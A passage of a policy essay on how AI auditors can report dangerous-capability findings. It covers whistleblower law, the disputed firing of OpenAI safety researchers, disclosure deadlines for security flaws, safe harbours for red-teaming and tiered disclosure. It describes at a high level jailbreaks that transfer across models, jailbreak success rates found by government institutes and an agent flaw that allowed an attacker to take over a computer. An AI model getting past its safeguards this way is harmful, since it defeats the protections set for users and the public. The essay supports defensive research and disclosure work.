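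This rule is becoming more useful as developers sell shares to the public, because they must then make many more statements to investors. Suppose a company's prospectus described its safeguards as effective when its managers knew of an undisputed finding that the safeguards had failed. An auditor's employee could reasonably see a possible securities violation in that statement, although the Commission's concern would be the misleading of investors and not the danger itself. A prospectus usually also contains broad warnings about risk, which make it harder to show that investors were misled.

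If the developer is a public company, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect an auditor's employees. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act's whistleblower protection covers employees of a public company's private contractors. The Act forbids the contractor to fire an employee for reporting shareholder fraud, but it doesn't require the developer to keep using the contractor.

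Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some Democratic support. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could not sign these rights away, and those who won a case could get reinstatement and double back pay.

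The bill would close two of California's gaps, since it covers contractors and doesn't require a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties. But it would protect people only from their employers, so an auditing organisation would gain little. Transformer described new federal protections as unlikely in the short term, and in October 2026 the Associated Press still described Congress as inactive on AI (ABC News, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

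### Three holders of the same finding

A safety employee at the developer, an employee of the auditor, and the auditing organisation might all hold the same dangerous-capability finding and want to tell an American or European regulator.

| Law | Developer's safety employee | Auditor's employee | Auditing organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected if the danger is catastrophic or the developer broke the Act | Probably not protected | Not protected |
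| California's section 1102.5 | Protected if reporting a suspected breach of law | The same, but only against the auditor | Not protected |
| New York's section 740 | Protected if reporting a danger or a suspected breach | Probably not, since the practice is not the auditor's own | Not protected if it has employees |
| EU directive | Protected if reporting a breach of the AI Act | Protected on the same terms | Some protection through the employee who reports |
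| Trade-secret immunity | Covers confidential reports of a suspected breach | The same | Doubtful |
| Securities Rule 21F-17 | Covers reports to the Commission about securities violations | The same | Doubtful |

In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a California appeals court held that section 1102.5 covers employees' reports of lawbreaking by third parties, not only by their employer. An auditor therefore can't fire an employee for telling the attorney general that a developer has broken SB 53. But the developer could still sue the auditor, because NDAs commonly make an organisation liable for what its staff disclose. The lawsuit might leave the auditor unable to pay its employees, including the one who made the report.

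The auditing organisation is the worst protected of the three, although it has the clearest institutional reason to speak. Remedies designed for employees, such as reinstatement, wouldn't suit it, because a court can't easily make a developer invite an auditor to test its next model. A useful American law would need to void the NDA for confidential reports to a named agency and prohibit developers from withdrawing the auditor's access in response.

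### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on the developer's staff being willing to talk to them. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

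OpenAI first said that the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". In an October 9 post quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it added that it had acted "after a thorough investigation". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no details. The company also denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

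The day before, the researchers had published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied any impropriety in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to The Information, a news site, concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized", and feared that the company would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

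Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

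Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, that it cited the handling of sensitive information, and that Korbak's job involved working with METR. They disagree about whether anyone broke a policy and whether the stated reasons were the real ones. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the researchers called the reasons pretexts. OpenAI denied this and said it had not abandoned its safety commitments. The researchers may also have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less outspoken. Outsiders can't judge without OpenAI's evidence, which the company may have legitimate privacy reasons not to publish.

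According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. This setting makes it harder to establish what someone shared, but many people use it for ordinary privacy, and it doesn't show that any message contained a secret. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

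On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman about OpenAI's firing of three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by November 13 and a promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They also wrote, citing the New York Times, that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face attack. Constantin doesn't identify the two employees.

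"Whistleblower" may be the wrong word for the three people OpenAI dismissed, since they deny disclosing anything without permission. SB 53 would not have protected a disclosure to METR or Redwood Research, because neither is a protected recipient. The three would have a stronger case if they had warned a superior about a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. They would then have to show that the warning contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them regardless.

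Employees who speak to auditors therefore rely on the developer's permission, and they may not know how far it extends. A developer that wants candid interviews could put in writing what its staff may tell an auditor and promise not to punish them for staying within those limits. Legislators could go further and protect disclosures to independent auditors. METR has kept its access to OpenAI so far, despite the researchers' fears. It is harder to know whether the people METR interviews have become more guarded.

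### The researcher who left Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI. His resignation letter drew more than 100 million views on X within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He testified to the New York City Council on October 5.

Coxon told the council that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, possibly ending in extinction. He said companies moved fast and left problems to fix later. He also said AI now writes most of their code and that staff no longer check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). These are serious claims from someone who had seen the work, but they are mostly a forecast and a description of the industry's culture. Press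 accounts of the hearing include no mention of a confidential test result or a specific breach of the law.

Jacob Coxon appeared at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He testified voluntarily, while two other former researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, testified under subpoena. The difference could matter to a witness with an NDA. If the NDA permits disclosures required by law, as one of OpenAI's published agreements with testers does, the witness could answer a subpoena but might not be covered when testifying voluntarily.

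No report identifies a whistleblower law that Coxon relied on. He had already left, so Anthropic could not fire him. California's section 1102.5 covers testimony before a public body, but only if the witness reasonably believes it reveals a violation of law. New York's section 740 covers former employees and testimony to an elected local body, and it also covers disclosures about dangers to the public. It might have protected him if New York law applied to his job and a court considered the danger he described specific enough. His best protection was probably that he had said little a company could sue over.

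Menin invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*), but an invitation from a speaker doesn't cancel an NDA. One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers who report violations a share of the fines recovered from AI companies. The money would reward them for reporting and help them through a period without work, but only where there was a violation to fine.

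### Developers' own policies

In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's NDAs seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop such reports and published its whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer found that the policy was general and gave few specific guarantees to people who use it. Reports also go through the company's legal team, which would have to defend OpenAI if a report led to a lawsuit. Such a vague policy may not reassure staff, because most of them can be dismissed at will and could lose valuable future payouts.

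Anthropic was preparing to publish its whistleblowing policy in late 2025, and Transformer expected it to be the second major AI company to do so. Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which campaigns for companies to publish these policies, also wanted them to publish how often staff use their reporting channels and what happens to the reports. OpenAI had not committed to publishing that information. Meta and Alphabet did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing a policy. Koch said an AI company he declined to name had sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

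A good internal policy can resolve a concern faster than a regulator can, and a developer may fix a problem that no law requires it to fix. But developers write these policies mainly for employees. They could easily extend the policies to auditors by giving auditors a named contact on the board and promising not to end their access over a good-faith report. Auditors could ask for both in their contracts.

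### The invented case

In the invented case, the developer's safety staff have the best legal protection but the least reason to use it, because they think the safeguards are good enough. They could tell California's attorney general about a catastrophic danger despite their NDAs. The auditor's biologists disagree with them about the safeguards, but SB 53 probably doesn't protect the biologists. If they reasonably suspect that the developer is breaking SB 53, section 1102.5 would bar the auditor from firing them for telling the attorney general, and the federal immunity would protect them from trade-secret claims. However, the developer might not violate its framework until it releases the model, so a misleading statement it has already made would be a firmer basis for a report. The developer could still sue the auditor for breach of contract or refuse to work with it again. The EU directive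 covers people like the biologists, but a Californian court would be unlikely to apply it to their employer's NDA. Their safest first step is to describe the finding in confidence to a lawyer, which the federal immunity allows if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation. They should not go to a journalist, because none of the American protections that apply to them covers that.

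## What can be borrowed from the disclosure of security flaws?

Security researchers often warn the public about dangerous software flaws without a whistleblower law or the maker's permission. Under a custom called coordinated disclosure, they tell the maker privately, give it a set time to fix the flaw, and then publish, even if the maker objects.

Auditors of frontier models could borrow the disclosure deadline and the practice of announcing early that a report exists. This approach works better for flaws in a model's safeguards, which the developer can usually fix, than for dangerous capabilities, which it often can't. It also depends on the finder being free to publish, and an auditor under an NDA usually isn't.

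### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malicious web page can take over a popular browser. The researcher sends the browser's maker a private report with the steps for reproducing the attack. The maker acknowledges the report, confirms the problem, writes a fix and sends it to users. When the deadline for disclosure arrives, the researcher publishes the details so that others can check the fix and avoid the same mistake.

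If several makers have the same flaw, or the maker doesn't reply, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how staff check a report, decide whether to take the case, contact the maker and plan a public note. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack time.

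Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, staff may tell trusted experts and operators of threatened infrastructure about a flaw before the public. They also publish the product maker's reply, even if it contradicts their own assessment. A developer that disputes an auditor's finding could have the same right of reply, which would address its concern about accuracy without giving it the right to approve what the auditor discloses.

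Two international standards cover the maker's side of the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advice to users, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and repairing flaws inside the company. Neither sets a fixed deadline for publication, so finders and coordinators choose their own.

### The current deadlines

Those deadlines are getting shorter. On November 13, Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced new ones for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) did the same for flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software.

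| | Time from report to publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | Sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, the details are already public or the maker asks; later in rare cases |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner for active attacks or especially serious threats; later if the repair means changing a standard or the core of an operating system |
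| Anthropic | 90 days; from January 1, 2027, 30 for severe flaws and 45 for others | Seven days if attackers are already using the flaw; a negotiated date if nobody can repair it quickly |

Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which the new deadlines replaced, the team waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing details, so that users could install it. Silvanovich explains that attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so the extra month mostly gave people a false sense of secrecy.

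AI also makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Another firm, Wiz, found it independently. An auditor who keeps quiet about a flaw in a released model should expect others to find it too, including some who won't report it.

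### Why a deadline changes what the maker does

When a maker can keep a flaw secret, it pays for the repair, while its customers bear most of the risk of delay. Once the maker knows when the flaw will be published, delay becomes risky for it too, because customers will learn that it was warned and did nothing. The finder can create this pressure without proving negligence or persuading a regulator to act.

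There is decent evidence that disclosure gets flaws fixed sooner. Arora and colleagues (2010) estimated that it made software makers nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy* gives Google's figure that makers fixed 97.7% of the flaws in Project Zero's reports within the deadline, though this doesn't show how many they would have fixed anyway.

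Makers have reasonably objected to Project Zero that publishing unrepaired flaws could help attackers, that staff might fix a minor flaw with a deadline before a worse one that has none, and that companies that can't meet a deadline might stop trying. These objections are partly why Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages rather than all at once. CERT/CC answers the more general case for secrecy by pointing out that researchers with no responsible way to publish often release everything to force the maker to act.

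A deadline's credibility also depends on whether the person who sets it keeps to it. Anthropic acknowledged in November that it had not yet published some severe flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier. It gave those responsible for the software another 30 days.

For auditors, the closest equivalent so far to the disclosure deadlines used for security flaws is the week's notice that METR gave four companies before publishing its Frontier Risk Report. OpenAI's published contract terms set no deadline for the company to approve an auditor's draft, so the draft could await approval until the finding no longer mattered.

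Project Zero also publishes early notices of the flaws it reports, which would help regulators. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the maker, product, report date and deadline, but no technical details. For example, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists reports the team sent to Apple on October 30, 2026, with deadlines of January 28.

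An auditor could do the same with a dangerous-capability finding. A regulator would need only a name and a date in the notice to know what to ask for. If the model's existence were still secret, the auditor could send the notice privately, though an NDA like OpenAI's would require permission even for that.

### The proposals for AI

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues for protecting people who test released models. At the time, the leading developers' terms of service banned much of this work, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney, for instance, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work.

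They proposed two voluntary promises, which they called safe harbours. In the legal one, a developer promises not to sue a researcher who acts in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. In the technical one, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to suspend the researcher's account, offers an appeal if it does, and lets independent reviewers assess applications for research access. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

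Criminals might pose as researchers to gain protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection depends on conduct, so anyone who misuses a model or breaks the disclosure rules loses it. This is a good answer for lawsuits, where conduct is judged after the fact. It is a weaker answer for account suspensions, because a developer can't safely let a stranger extract instructions for a pathogen and check the stranger's motives afterwards. For accounts, they suggest letting trusted universities or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance, which is more plausible.

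The paper also argues that a developer should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that power for themselves. No company's promise can protect a researcher from criminal prosecution, although the US Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 against charging people for good-faith security research.

A model can behave dangerously without anyone breaking into it, so *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a disclosure process that covers more than security flaws. Organisers tried such a process at the DEF CON hacking conference that year, with an independent panel to settle disputes about whether a flaw was real.

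Longpre and another group of co-authors followed with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which grew out of a 2024 workshop. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better infrastructure for sharing reports. For sharing reports, the paper proposed a central body that would pass each one to every developer it concerned.

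### What developers and governments have adopted

Standard reports have made the most progress. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a free online form that produces a standard report on a flaw in any AI system. The form has only six required fields, and the reporter can send the report to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once. One of the recipients is CERT/CC, whose staff can contact other affected companies. CERT/CC's role is fairly close to that of the proposed coordination centre, though it can't make a developer respond.

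FLARE-AI's designers also compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws or incidents. Nine offered some route to publication, eight had processes to share reports with other organisations, and three accepted anonymous reports. The designers found little evidence that AI developers tell competitors about flaws their models may share. They have not yet measured whether their own form gets flaws fixed faster, and it does not produce reports in the formats that regulators such as the EU's AI Office require.

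Progress on safe harbours has been patchier. OpenAI read an early draft of the 2024 paper and extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the authors thought its scope was still unclear. For released models, the closest equivalent to coordinated disclosure in any of the rules for frontier AI is the EU code's promise not to retaliate against evaluators, which usually limits delays in publication to 30 business days.

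US authorities have offered researchers less protection. Researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright law that bans bypassing technical locks, but the Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, reasoning that most of the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms. Disclose.io, which campaigns for the protection of security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI, four of which had become law, in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills don't make researchers liable for anything, but none has a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model.

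The federal government has also started a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate the repair of software flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that experts found the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. The programme covers flaws in ordinary software, so a finding about a model's knowledge of biology would not obviously belong there.

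### Bug bounties and their secrecy terms

Developers including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Many cover only conventional security flaws, such as access to other people's accounts, and exclude harmful answers from models. Anthropic opened a bounty for model safety in 2024, but only to invited researchers.

The bounties most similar to a search for dangerous capabilities can have strict secrecy terms. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single method of making GPT-5 answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to sign an NDA that covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. OpenAI's ordinary disclosure policy is looser. Researchers must keep a flaw confidential until the company authorises its release, which it aims to do within 90 days. OpenAI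 faces no consequence if it misses that target, whereas Project Zero publishes when its deadline expires.

Keeping a working attack secret is sensible, and bounties attract people who might otherwise sell the attack to criminals. But a finder who accepts a bounty's secrecy terms effectively sells the right to warn anyone else. The terms could keep the details of the attack secret and still let the finder say, after a fixed period, that it existed and whether the company had fixed it.

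### A capability may have no patch

A developer can often repair a safeguard quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is much harder, because the knowledge that makes it useful to vaccine researchers can also help someone build a weapon. The developer can instead restrict access by adding filters, limiting the model to vetted customers or not releasing it.

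Software makers face a milder version of this problem. Some temporarily switch off part of a program when a flaw is found. Anthropic will negotiate the disclosure date if the fix requires changing a technical standard. A deadline can still help when no complete fix exists, because it can push a developer to restrict access.

The bigger difference is when the danger to the public begins. Users of a flawed browser are already at risk when the flaw is reported, so it makes sense to count the days from the report. Customers can't misuse a model before they have it, so the deadline for an unreleased model should depend on the release date. A 90-day deadline would come too late if the release were two weeks away, and if the developer postponed the release for a year, publishing on day 90 would put pressure on a company that was already being careful. Danger from the company's own use of the model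 is an exception, because it may have begun already.

Auditors and developers will also disagree about whether a repair is good enough. Project Zero had the same problem and sometimes exchanged several messages over a single flaw. Under its new policy, it publishes on schedule whether or not the flaw is fixed. Safeguards are even harder to judge because a model may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. A disclosure timetable that pauses until both sides agree the safeguards are adequate might never finish.

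### One flaw may affect many models

A trick for getting past one model's safeguards often works on others. Zou and colleagues (2023) developed strings of odd-looking text on openly available models and found that the same strings worked on commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT. A researcher who reports such a flaw to only one developer leaves other developers' models exposed. Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser to FLARE-AI, says that people who report flaws seldom check every company's products.

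Coordinators have long experience with flaws that affect several companies' products. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (November 2026) covered a file-naming problem that several makers had patched. Some cases take months. Project Zero told chip makers in mid-2017 about Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the processors of most computers, and the public learned of them in January 2018. But an unrepaired flaw is more likely to leak when more companies know about it.

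Contracts make it harder for AI auditors to share what they find. An auditor that tests models for two rival developers may discover that both have the same weakness, but its NDA with each company may stop it from warning the other. Developers could solve this fairly easily by letting auditors report flaws in safeguards to a coordinator without naming the company. Developers have less reason to share news of a capability, because a rival whose model is less advanced has nothing to repair yet and would learn something commercially valuable.

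### Nobody can recall released weights

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights. If an auditor later finds a danger, the developer can publish a safer version, but it can't remove the copies that people already have.

Old software also stays in use for years, but most users install fixes because they want to protect themselves. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon would rather keep the unrepaired version. Publishing a flaw after the model's release can still help defenders prepare, but it can't get the developer to repair the copies such people keep. For these models, an auditor has to warn people before the release to have much chance of preventing harm.

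### Who is free to set a deadline?

Project Zero can set deadlines because it tests products that anyone can get and owes their makers no confidentiality. Researchers who test a public AI model are in a similar position, though they may lose their accounts for breaking the terms of service. Gray Swan publishes its results on released models without waiting for anyone's approval.

An auditor who got access by contract is more like a security consultant. RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy*, for example, applies the firm's 45-day deadline only to makers "without an active contract". Paying clients usually decide for themselves what to publish about their own systems.

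Few people object to this in ordinary security, because independent researchers can examine the same product once it is on sale. Before a frontier model is released, only the company, the auditors it has chosen and perhaps a government institute can examine it. If the auditors' contracts keep them quiet, no independent researcher can find and report the same problems. This is a strong reason to treat auditors of unreleased models differently from ordinary consultants.

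The auditor could wait until the model is released and repeat its tests through a public account. But the developer might claim that the auditor used confidential information to design the tests, and the public version may behave differently from the one the auditor saw. A second auditor with no contract would be safer, provided it designed the tests itself. That auditor would probably need weeks to reach the same finding, and the model would already be in use during that time.

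The better solution is to write the deadline into the contract before testing starts. The developer could have a few days to correct errors and identify dangerous details or trade secrets. The auditor could then publish the rest. Developers may refuse, and an auditor that needs the access may give in. That would be less likely if all serious auditors insisted on the same standard terms.

### The invented case

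With two weeks left before the release, a workable timetable might look like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor sends a written report to the developer's safety staff and board |
| 1 | The developer acknowledges it and names someone with the power to delay the release |
| 4 | The developer improves the safeguards, restricts access, postpones the release or explains in writing why it disagrees |
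| 5 to 8 | If they still disagree, an outside expert whom both sides trust reviews the evidence |
| 9 | If that doesn't settle the matter, the auditor privately sends its conclusion, the evidence and the developer's reply to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| 13 | The auditor publishes a short statement about the capability and the dispute, with the developer's reply |
| 14 | The developer releases the model |

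If the developer postponed the release, the date of the public statement would move with it. The auditor can send the report on day 0 without anyone's permission, because its NDA lets it talk to the developer. The developer would have to agree in writing to every step that involves outsiders, including the expert's review, the message to the government and the public statement. The expert would have to accept confidentiality, and the government centre would have to be willing to receive the evidence and keep it secure. The auditor's directors would have to accept the risk of losing a client. The developer has little reason to agree now, since it thinks its safeguards are good enough and never promised a deadline. It might have agreed before the testing began, when neither side knew what the auditor would find.

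## How much of a dangerous finding should be made public?

An auditor who is free to publish a dangerous finding still has to decide how much detail to include. Too much detail could help attackers, but without enough of it customers and lawmakers have no reason to believe the warning. In most cases the auditor can publish its conclusion, the main scores and a general account of its testing, and give the rest only to people who need it to check or fix the problem.

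### How publication can help an attacker

A report on a biological test can do harm in two ways. It may contain what researchers call an information hazard, meaning details an attacker could use, such as prompts that get past a safeguard. It may also create what they call an attention hazard by leading someone to try misusing a model.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) takes attention hazards very seriously. It argues that defenders who haven't yet prepared countermeasures can prevent harm only if malicious people either don't know that a capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Publishing even the bare conclusion that a model has the capability removes the first protection.

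This argument was stronger in 2024, because developers and auditors now publish such conclusions themselves, as OpenAI did about Astra's hacking ability and SecureBio does about virology. Another general statement that models contain dangerous biological knowledge probably gives few people a new idea. But attackers can still learn which model to use from a statement that a particular one is on sale with weak safeguards.

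Most attackers can't use a model before its release, so a warning about it mainly interests people who might steal the model. Attackers can target auditors too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believed they had obtained no sensitive information.

Publication can also spoil a test. If the questions appear online, developers may train later models on them, and a high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this benchmark contamination. This risk gives auditors a reason to withhold even harmless questions.

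### Who needs which part?

A finding has four parts that an auditor can disclose separately. The conclusion might be that a model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon. The evidence is the scores and comparisons that support the conclusion, the method is how the auditor tested the model, and the outputs are the model's answers.

| Recipient | Conclusion | Evidence | Method | Outputs |
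|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety staff | Yes | All of it | Full details | Yes |
| Developer's board | Yes | Summary, including disagreements | Summary | No |
| Government specialists | Yes | All of it | Full details | Yes, in a secure facility |
| Other developers | Yes | Summary | Enough to test their own models | Rarely |
| Affected third parties | The part that concerns them | Records of what happened to them | Only if it helps them repair the damage | Only those that affected them |
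| The public | Yes | Main scores and limitations | General description | No |

Government specialists need the outputs because instructions can look convincing and still fail in a laboratory. An official checking whether a developer followed its safety framework can usually rely on the specialists' opinion.

### Three proposals for tiered disclosure

Under tiered disclosure, different groups receive different versions of a finding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes three tiers. The public gets the research question, the general method, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted agencies, researchers and other developers also get detailed methods and descriptions of how an attack might work. Specific vulnerabilities and private test questions go only to those who need them to protect the model, such as its developer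 or a national security agency. More people may learn about a vulnerability once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

These are sensible defaults, but the Forum allows the tier to change depending on the results. Some experts it consulted wanted more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability, so that others can check the claim. If the model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. There is a security reason for this difference, but it means that a developer can publish reassuring results in full while saying very little about worrying ones.

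*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers share evidence of dangerous capabilities with governments, independent experts and other developers. Only governments would learn about a model's architecture, training data and computing power. A developer would receive its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own. Reports to rivals could omit the company's name, but governments with good information security would be given it.

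O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and proposed a government coordinator, modelled loosely on those that handle software flaws. Anyone who found a dangerous capability, including a contracted evaluator such as METR, could report it to the coordinator, which would pass serious reports to "defenders" such as health agencies, AI companies and firms that make DNA to order. The researchers estimated that an office of 15 people could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million.

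O'Brien and colleagues would leave architecture, training data and training techniques out of these reports because thieves might want them. Kolt and colleagues thought governments needed this information to understand the technology. The narrower report suits an auditor better, because the developer can't object that it gives away training methods, and a biologist can still explain what the model does.

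Both plans concentrate on experts and officials, who can act without alerting attackers. The public also needs enough information to judge whether a developer's tests were any good. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions one attempt to provide that information, the STREAM standard, which METR's staff helped write. STREAM lists what companies should share to show that their chemical and biological evaluations are rigorous.

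Congress has not created the coordinator, and the 2023 executive order that both proposals were meant to build on is no longer in force. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) performs part of the role, because in June 2025 the Commerce Department made it the industry's main government contact for testing. But developers don't have to send it their findings.

### What developers tell each other

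Sharing among developers has advanced further. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempted theft, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing evaluations or improving safeguards.

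The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. In May, the Forum said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives the number of reports or describes a danger that one company found and another fixed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often members share dangerous-capability findings, which are more commercially awkward to share than jailbreaks.

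An auditor's finding can enter this exchange if the developer passes it on. In early 2026 the Forum planned to invite other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still exploring how to share information with governments. It also warned that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to a regulator. That is probably true, but without a separate duty to report, six companies could know about a danger without any regulator knowing.

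### What the government institutes publish

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute can handle more dangerous details than most private auditors because they can work with weapons and intelligence specialists. But they depend on developers to voluntarily give them access to unreleased models. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models before and after release. It didn't publish the agreements, so readers couldn't see who controlled the publication of findings.

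The British institute said in 2024 that it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate its tests. It planned to publish selected results without proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. It gives developers feedback but doesn't certify models as safe or decide whether a company may release them.

The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published a joint report four weeks after the release. They named the model, gave scores and disclosed that jailbreaks had defeated its built-in safeguards in most of the American tests. Those jailbreaks were already public, so the report gave attackers little new information.

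They have been more careful with new flaws. In 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, and the public learned about them roughly two months later.

The UK AI Security Institute sometimes withholds the model's name. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), it reported finding jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests in every system it tested. One took ten minutes to find and another took more than seven hours. Lawmakers could learn about the general problem from the report, but customers couldn't use it to choose the safer product because it didn't identify the systems.

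In April 2026 the institute published its finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which most people could not yet use, had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. A company's security team can learn from that result that it should prepare, without anyone learning how to carry out the attack. An auditor could describe a biological finding in much the same way.

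CAISI has been blunter about Chinese models, which it can download without permission. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The difference may be real, but an institute can also more easily publish embarrassing results about a company that doesn't give it access.

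Other laws limit what the institutes may disclose. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for US officials to reveal companies' trade secrets without legal authority. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 criminalizes some damaging disclosures by civil servants and government contractors.

### When national-security secrecy applies

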